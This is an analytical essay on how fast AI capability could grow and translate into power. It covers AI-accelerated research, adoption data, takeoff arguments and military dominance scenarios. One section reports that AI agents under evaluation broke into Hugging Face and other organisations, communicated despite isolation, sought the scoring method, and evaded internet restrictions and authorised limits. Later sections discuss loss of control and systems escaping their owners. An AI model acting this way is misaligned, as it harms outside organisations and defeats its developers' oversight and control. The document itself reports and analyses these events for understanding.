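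Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in a model's input data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

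They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all of the engineering unaided. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When the agents' own reviews of their drafts were repeatedly negative, they added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

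Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already argued that AI is a normal technology. Still, the twelve collaborators who made predictions beforehand didn't consider failure certain, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, as nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed stronger models, which may do better.

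Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is research on open questions and how much is improving well-specified scores. Anthropic thinks most of it is improving scores, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If Anthropic is right, agents that can't write an acceptable conference paper could still speed up most of the work.

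### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do, regardless of who built them or how much AI helped build them. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded as often on tasks that take people about 12 hours.

These two results alone imply a doubling every 3.2 months. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Anthropic gives roughly four months for the recent trend and seven months for the earlier one. The estimates vary with the models and years covered, but all the recent figures indicate faster growth than before 2024.

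METR then estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. That is the upper end of what METR can measure with its current tasks, and it regards anything higher as unreliable. To establish a horizon of 30 hours, METR would need many tasks of about that length, so that the model could pass some and fail others. With only a few such tasks, one lucky success could move the estimate by many hours, and the result would depend largely on a curve fitted to shorter tasks.

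Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress accelerated again in the summer of 2026, when the companies reported the steepest rise in agents' work. A longer horizon also doesn't show what caused it, since companies were buying more chips throughout the period.

### Twice the old pace

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the feedback loop. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff had access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. Infobae reports that progress on the benchmark index Anthropic uses was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more uncertainty, ranges from 1.3 to 3.

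METR is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. In the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them and that its fully autonomous contributions still matter little.

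Anthropic had published lower estimates shortly before METR's. In September, the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's number is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his, and promised a report on where the company stands against that policy.

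Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow.

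A doubling also does not prove that the loop can sustain an acceleration. Researchers who adopt a much better tool can speed up once and then stay at the new pace. If Anthropic is still moving at about twice its old rate in late 2027, that is probably what happened. If it has reached four times the old rate, with staff and chips growing no faster than before, better AI is probably producing still better AI at an increasing rate.

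### What a steady index can mean

Public data show no comparable acceleration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, so that it can keep rising after models master the easier ones. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, with no clear break in the trend.

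The two findings are compatible. Epoch's frontier is the best score from any company, so one company can speed up without changing the trend much. Whether unreleased models are counted also makes a large difference. thezvi notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but the internal models rule this out. A foreign government that relied on published scores could therefore have missed the acceleration.

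Even if the steady trend held inside the laboratories, it would not show that AI contributes little to research. Two hypothetical laboratories each gain 15 points a year, and in both, new staff and chips multiply research effort by 1.6 over the year. They differ in how much AI adds and in how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

| | Weak loop | Loop that offsets rising difficulty |
|---|---|---|
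| Growth in effort from staff and chips | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Growth in productivity from AI | none | 1.5 times |
| Growth in effort needed per point | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Pace after a year | 15 points a year | 15 points a year |
| Pace after a year without the AI gain | 15 points a year | 10 points a year |

In the first laboratory AI has added nothing, and in the second it has prevented a sharp slowdown. An outsider could not tell them apart by their scores, headcounts and stocks of chips. Freezing recruitment and chip purchases wouldn't reveal the difference either, because both laboratories would slow down by the same amount.

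An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving similar teams comparable problems and the same chips, with some teams using current AI and others using only tools from a year earlier. If both groups made equal progress, the loop would be weak. If the group with current AI did much better while the index stayed on trend, AI would be compensating for harder problems. The test would have to run for months and cover whole research projects, since faster coding alone may only shift the bottleneck to another part of the work. A company racing its competitors has little reason to withhold its best tools from some of its researchers for that long.

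Other data could narrow the range. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and suggest tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. A rising share might mean machines are replacing researchers, but it could also mean chips have become more expensive.

### Lossy self-improvement

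In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to building AI, but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. He thinks too much is lost between one generation of models and the next for an intelligence explosion to follow.

Some of the loss arises because agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but users may not find the resulting model any better. The best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He remembers the excitement during his doctorate about "AutoML", software that was supposed to find better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

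Running more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four at once and may gain something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects the final constraints to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time experiments take. Executives will also still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, which he considers a smaller but permanent obstacle.

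Much of the 2026 evidence fits this account. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues succeeded at engineering but failed at judgement, OpenAI's agents do very little planning, and Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck. The doubling at Anthropic fits Lambert's forecast less well, although he did expect 2026 to feel like a huge step, and his argument is about whether more steps of that size will follow. Its weakest point is the assumption that models will keep lacking research judgement, because Anthropic's tests suggest that this has improved somewhat too.

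### The supply of training data

An AI that had mastered AI research would still have to learn other skills. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the disagreement over how long this would take. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, expects automated researchers to find learning methods that need much less data. Humans show that such methods are possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, orders of magnitude less than the self-driving car company Waymo needed. A system that learned efficiently could train mostly in simulation and check the results against a small amount of real-world data.

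Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, replies that even AI research depends on data nobody has collected, and that greater efficiency can't make up for its absence. Running a huge computing cluster, coordinating dozens of projects and making chips all rely on knowledge that people hold in their heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed thinks it would take months to gather enough recordings, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. He thinks delays like these would stretch a takeoff by several years.

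Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI companies, reports a similar shortage. He needs security experts to design tasks that teach models to resist attacks, and the supply of good ones is limited. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to work around such shortages. Money can attract more experts, but it helps less when the information comes from a process that takes years.

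The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Davidson's side thinks AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics expect it to take five years, 20 years or longer. Even five years would give rivals time to copy the leader and governments time to respond. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no sign that data, algorithms or compute would seriously hold back progress in the following 12 months. But it changed its view of these obstacles several times during the work, and says it isn't confident in the conclusion.

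## The case for gradual change in AI as Normal Technology

The dispute over training data is about how soon AI could learn skills outside AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think most of the delay comes later, when people put those skills to use. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, even if the models keep improving rapidly.

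*AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The paper argues that AI will nonetheless spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Its case is therefore mainly against the claim that capability would quickly turn into power, and only secondarily against the claim that capability would jump.

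### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. Researchers improve the underlying methods, companies build products on them, individuals start using the products, and finally organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of them. In software engineering, the methods are language models and the products are coding agents, which programmers are now learning to use well. Narayanan said in a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the last stage has barely begun even in this field. He expects it to take decades.

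The main precedent in *AI as Normal Technology* is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, and belts and gears carried its power to the machines. Owners first replaced the steam equipment with electric generators and changed nothing else, which didn't work. The gains came once they used electricity to put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole building around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. All this took 40 years, and better generators would not have shortened it much.

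Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access to AI from use of it in a September 2025 guide to the essay, on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. A company can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, which makes AI seem to spread faster than any earlier technology, but use can take much longer to grow. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The same example also shows that a barrier to use can be removed quickly. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything.

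AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect magazine cites two of the pair's examples. Hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis often fail in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Doctors do use AI, but often to transcribe dictated notes. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

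Narayanan's research group has tried to use measurements to explain why. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a hospital could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Standard benchmarks give both kinds of agent the same score. The group therefore measured reliability separately, including whether agents behaved consistently and whether they could tell when they had failed. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

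An army would have similar reasons to hesitate before handing AI a missile-warning system. But malpractice liability and regulation cause much of hospitals' delay in adopting AI, and a government that feared losing a war could set such rules aside.

### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on what AI can achieve lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan's example is medicine, where a new treatment may need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients. He also argues that AI that improves itself, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence are separate things, none of which implies any of the others. He therefore rejects the idea that the first country to reach a laboratory milestone will collect the economic rewards.

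*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that trained people with good tools are already close to the limit of what is possible in many tasks. No intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. The paper predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

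The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People who give to charity aren't necessarily acting against their own interests, so this isn't quite the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed. But it suggests that AI can surpass humans at persuasion by more than the pair assumed, and persuasion could help an AI system get around institutions.

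### A slightly worse system comes first

Paul Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" argues against a sudden jump in capability itself. If somebody can build an AI system that transforms the world, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. That earlier system would already be very valuable, so many people would try to build it and would use it once they succeeded. By the time the transformative system arrived, its predecessors would have changed the economy and its builders' rivals would have something nearly as good. The new system would have to outcompete a world already using advanced AI, rather than the world of 2018, when Christiano was writing.

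Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. A system that is mediocre at this work should come before one that is excellent at it, and the mediocre system will already have made the easiest improvements.

Critics of the gradual view point to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related and have broadly similar brains, yet only humans built cities and rockets, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, so large, easy gains in those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI companies are looking for useful abilities directly, so they should find such gains early, while they are still small.

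This reply is strongest when many well-funded groups pursue the same kind of system, as they do now, and weaker if one group finds an approach that the others have neglected. Continuous progress also doesn't guarantee much time to prepare. If each model is only slightly better than the last but a new one arrives every few weeks, a parliament may still be debating the first when the tenth is released. And people can use earlier models to prepare for later ones only if developers release them or at least let others know what they can do.

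### What the adoption figures show

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses the share of firms that say they use AI in a regular US Census Bureau survey, which rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At this pace of half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031, though adoption of a new technology often speeds up before it levels off. The survey question also sets a low bar, because a firm can say yes without having reorganised anything.

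Large companies have moved faster but have seen little benefit so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern early in diffusion, but it would also appear if AI were never going to raise profits much.

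Software is the best place to look for a quick effect from AI, since programmers adopted it early and can distribute their work instantly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Narayanan's account of the job implies a gap of about this size. He estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a project would take 79% as long, so engineers could finish about 27% more projects. Even instant coding would raise output by no more than 50%. The 27% may be close to the measured 30% partly by luck,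 because 180% is the top of a range and measures activity rather than speed.

These figures are good evidence that AI is turning into economic power slowly, but much weaker evidence about military power, because an army or an intelligence agency can gain an advantage from AI that most firms have never used.

### Waiting for experiments

Physical experiments are a separate obstacle, because even an organisation that had fully adapted to AI would have to wait for their results. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026), who works at the drug company Pfizer, tried to show how much this limits a superintelligent system. He was arguing against the scenario of a takeoff that lasts from minutes to a couple of weeks.

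In Luuk's simulation, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time, some of which become testable only after it has confirmed others. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the most productive hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, however intelligent the agent is.

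If a share r of the available hypotheses is productive, an agent's next choice is productive with probability β + (1 − β)r, where β is 0.1 for the ordinary agent and 0.9 for the superintelligent one. When half the hypotheses are productive, the ordinary agent chooses a productive one 55% of the time and the superintelligent agent 95% of the time, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. When one in a hundred is productive, it is 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

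Luuk ran six scenarios, two of which required approvals that delayed certain important tests. The results below are the average times the agents took to make every discovery available to them.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no added dead ends, digital tests | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many dead ends, digital tests | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
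| Little known, digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Little known, digital tests, approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Little known, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Little known, physical tests, approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-up of 1.8 comes from the easiest scenario, in which tests are fast and even a random choice often succeeds, so it doesn't measure how much laboratory work would slow superintelligence down. The superintelligent agent has its largest relative advantage, 8.9, in the physical scenario. But even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital scenario. Luuk concludes that advocates of fast takeoff face a dilemma, because intelligence helps most where the search is hard, but hard searches in the physical world require slow tests.

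Much of this follows from the numbers he put in. He assumed that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones, so progress predictably takes about 95 times as long. The ceiling of 9 depends on rating the ordinary agent at 0.1. With a rating of 0.009 instead, the superintelligent agent was 55 times as fast in the physical scenario. The simulation also leaves out rival agents and discoveries made by reasoning alone. Each of its tests gives only a yes or no, whereas one real experiment can inform many hypotheses.

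Luuk calls the fixed length of a test the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligent system might invent a faster substitute for a slow experiment, or an instrument that sped up later tests. He replies that somebody would still have to validate each new method by experiment, but he admits that the simulation leaves out the time a validated method could save.

Even on Luuk's own figures, a superintelligent system would need only about 13 months for physical research that would otherwise take ten years. That rules out the scenario he set out to test, a new weapon within two weeks of the system's creation, but it would still give the system's owner a head start of almost nine years over a rival working at the old speed. Luuk also accepts that digital work is an exception, because its tests can run at computer speed. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how quickly AI could produce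 new physical technology than of how quickly it could improve its own software.

### Whether flawed systems give a usable warning

Gradualists often assume that imperfect AI systems will cause visible but survivable accidents, and that people will respond before stronger systems exist. This assumption was tested between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

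Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents had probably been responsible. Anthropic took longer to report its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

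The companies did respond. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused the part of its training that prepares models for release for two weeks. It also kept on hold until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But by 3 September, OpenAI had begun releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

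On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and within five days announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the broader pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

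A company gave up training time and a product launch because of the warning. But the first round of changes didn't prevent another failure within a month of the largest run restarting. Each company also paused voluntarily, and no rule required its competitors to do the same. A nine-day delay matters little if takeoff lasts several years, but it could be most of the time available if takeoff lasts days or weeks. More capable agents might also leave fewer traces, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew.

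The break-in poses a problem for one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. They say in their guide that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a developer's test. They could answer that giving an agent access to real computers is already a form of deployment. But then deployment can begin inside a laboratory, before any customer, regulator or professional body has had a chance to slow it down.

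The journalist Derek Thompson admires the economic argument in *AI as Normal Technology* but is far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that an attacker can cause harm without first going through the slow process of organisational adoption. For such risks it relies on stronger defences, such as AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. It also warns that the US government has been poor at organising this protection, and that many systems will be at real risk in the meantime.

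### Fast inside the laboratory, slow outside

The main reply to the gradualists is that AI can advance quickly inside a laboratory even if it spreads slowly outside. An AI company that automates its own research is the first user of its own invention. It can do this without customers or a regulator's approval, and it can change its working methods in a few days. Its research is mostly digital, so it falls largely within the exception that Luuk allows, although large training runs and experiments still take time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

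Nathan Lambert rejected the *AI 2027* scenario in *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects. A reader who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible summarised its reasoning in a comment. In this summary, AI first becomes able to do all the programming involved in AI research, which makes that research about five times as fast. Humans alone would then need about five years to develop AI that can do every part of the research, including the messy parts Lambert stresses. At five times the speed, this would take one year. The reader thinks three times is more realistic, which would make it 20 months.

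With a fifth of its compute, the company could then run the equivalent of 8 million human researchers. In the scenario, they make progress about 25 times as fast, completing a year's worth in two weeks. All of these numbers are guesses, and the objections about experiments and data apply to each step. But none of the steps depends on how many firms use AI. If the crucial phase took a year, the Census figure would rise from 22% to about 28% at its recent pace, and someone watching only adoption would see nothing unusual.

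The separation also weakens Christiano's argument. There would still be a slightly worse system before the transformative one, but it might exist only inside the company, for a few weeks, so rivals could neither buy nor study it. When the company used its best system, it wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt. It could sell the system to a single government, or the government could take control of it.

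Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way towards this view. In their September 2025 guide, they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. Ten months later, Narayanan told an audience that self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory and that people should take it seriously. He added that companies use the term for very different things. At one extreme, a program tries many small changes to a model's design and keeps those that work. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI systems. He expects the near-term version to improve easily measured qualities, such as speed and efficiency, far more than creativity.

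His more basic answer is that even complete success in the laboratory would leave the external limits in place. That argument is reasonable for medicine and most ordinary work, but less convincing for hacking, where the pair accept that an attacker can skip the slow stages. In a footnote to their guide, they also admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. Slow adoption therefore can't rule out a fast takeoff.

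Several kinds of evidence would point to a separation. Lambert suggests looking at how companies divide their compute. He expects the share spent on serving customers to rise, whereas companies would put research first if more of it brought explosive progress. A lasting shift towards research while paying customers were short of compute would therefore count against him. So would a growing gap between a company's internal and released models on the same tests, although shelving a model for safety reasons would also widen that gap. In that case, it would matter whether the company still used the shelved model for its own research.

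Sarma and colleagues propose two thresholds at which governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. One is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI that automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, under human supervision. The RAND team warns that outsiders would get a far less reliable figure if they tried to infer it from indirect signs, and it wants laboratories to agree on common ways of measuring it.

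## How Situational Awareness gets from a lead of months to dominance

A company that quickly gained a lead in AI inside its own laboratory would still have to turn that lead into power over states. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known argument that it could. He expects superintelligence to give its owner "complete dominance" over everyone without it, and wants the United States and its allies to build it first.

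### From automated research to disarmed rivals

Situational Awareness starts from an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in a few months. A rival only slightly behind could then face a far stronger system. The leader uses that system to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade. At that pace, an army that began with horses and rifles would have tanks within a couple of years, and supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

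*Situational Awareness* uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead can matter in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

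Aschenbrenner thinks that once robots fully automate labour, economic growth could rise to tens of percent a year and the leader could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Even nuclear weapons might not protect a rival, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and interceptors could stop any missiles the rival still launched.

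Aschenbrenner is less confident that a short lead would be decisive. He says one to three years could bring an advantage like the coalition's over Iraq, and a couple of years would mean complete dominance. He thinks a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive, but only if the intelligence explosion is rapid. In that case the leader would rely on what the first superintelligent systems could do before wide deployment, such as shutting down armies by hacking or threatening enemy leaders with small drone swarms. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

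William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse share several of these premises in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade. In their model, this requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but even their conservative scenario has AI increasing research effort about ten-million-fold. They also expect automated industry to shift power between countries, perhaps decisively. However, they don't assume that the country with the best AI would benefit most, because an authoritarian state that reinvested more of its output, or ignored environmental rules, might build factories faster than a democracy that was ahead in software.

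### The arithmetic of a lead

Some people who expect a race to superintelligence go further and argue that the leader's advantage can only grow, because the best AI also makes the fastest improvements to AI. The gap in ability does grow while progress is speeding up, but the leader doesn't necessarily end up more months ahead.

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader and later accelerates in the same way. It will always be four months behind, but when both are moving at ten times today's pace, four months of progress equals 40 months at today's pace. At 25 times, it equals more than eight years.

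If technology advances ten times as fast as it does today, a four-month lead equals forty months of progress at the current rate, well short of the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq. Matching the coalition's lead would require a calendar lead of two to three years, which is close to what Aschenbrenner says. For four months to be enough, weapons technology would have to advance 60 to 90 times as fast as it does now. Aschenbrenner describes a century of progress in under a decade, which implies a speed-up of somewhat more than ten times.

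A shorter technological lead could still matter if the leading country made the right invention during it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Manhattan Project takes about three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. A country four months ahead would have had the bomb while its rival was still starting work. But this assumes that people could also have built the project's enormous uranium and plutonium plants ten times as fast.

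How long a gap lasts depends on when the acceleration ends. In the following example, the leader moves at ten times today's pace for a year, making ten years' worth of progress, and then returns to today's pace. One follower does the same four months later. Another also starts four months later but, with less compute, moves at only five times today's pace until it has made the same ten years of progress. In the last column, this slower follower also gets a stolen copy of the leader's best model in month 8. All gaps are in months of progress at today's pace.

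| Months since the leader sped up | Gap to a follower on the same path | Gap to a follower at half the speed | Gap to the slower follower if it steals the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 4 |
| 28 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The follower on the same path faces the full 40-month gap for only eight months. A shortage of compute for the follower helps the leader more than the original head start does, because it doubles the largest gap and keeps it wide for much longer. Theft removes the gap at once, but the gap reopens if the thief can't run as many automated researchers as the leader.

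Copying works more slowly than theft. A follower that could reproduce every advance one month after the leader made it would never be more than ten months of present-day progress behind. But the follower can copy published methods only if the leader still publishes, and it can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model (distillation) only if the rival lets outsiders use its best one.

Aschenbrenner's case for American dominance depends on American laboratories becoming much more secure. He argued in 2024 that they were so badly protected that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even the finished system. China might then go through the intelligence explosion faster than the United States by taking fewer precautions. He also doubted that a lack of chips would hold China back for long. By his estimate, Huawei's AI chip was only two to three times worse for its price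 than Nvidia's equivalent, and China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might also have to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems. A country with a two-year lead would still be ahead afterwards, but one with a four-month lead would be two months behind unless its rival paused as well.

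### A rival one level behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that AGI may come soon, even defined as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They doubt that reaching it first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which might require a wide gap in capability. An actor at capability level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who want to race seem instead to imagine a capability level at which AI overpowers everyone with anything weaker.

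The levels are only an illustration of why speed matters. If each one took four months at today's pace, a four-month lead at ten times that pace would cover ten levels, and a 15-level gap would require a six-month lead. Superiority over the armies of 2026 would be much easier to achieve, but it would be little help against a rival whose army already had AI from a few months earlier.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect a narrow gap. Advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it. Researchers who use a five-level security scale generally put AI companies at levels 2 to 3, but keeping out a determined, well-funded state takes level 5. The companies probably couldn't reach level 5 with a few months of quick fixes. The two philosophers also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that advances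 in AI will quickly produce military dominance.

The obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader through many levels before anyone else started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the leader must stay in control of the AI to have a decisive advantage, and that very rapid development makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but a much weaker reason to expect the existing balance of power to survive, because a system that escaped its owner's control could upset that balance too.

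### Prepared defences and physical limits

Aschenbrenner's Iraqi example involves an army that was unready for the war it fought. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger considers a competent opponent. Weisiger separates the advantage of making better decisions from that of making them faster, and thinks people overrate both.

Better decisions help less in war than in science, because the enemy is trying to be unpredictable. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random will win a third of the rounds on average, however brilliant the opponent is. Armies have better and worse options, so intelligence helps them more than in that game, but it can't remove the risk. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had understood the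 plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AI might have found the same plan or a better one, but attacking would still have been a gamble.

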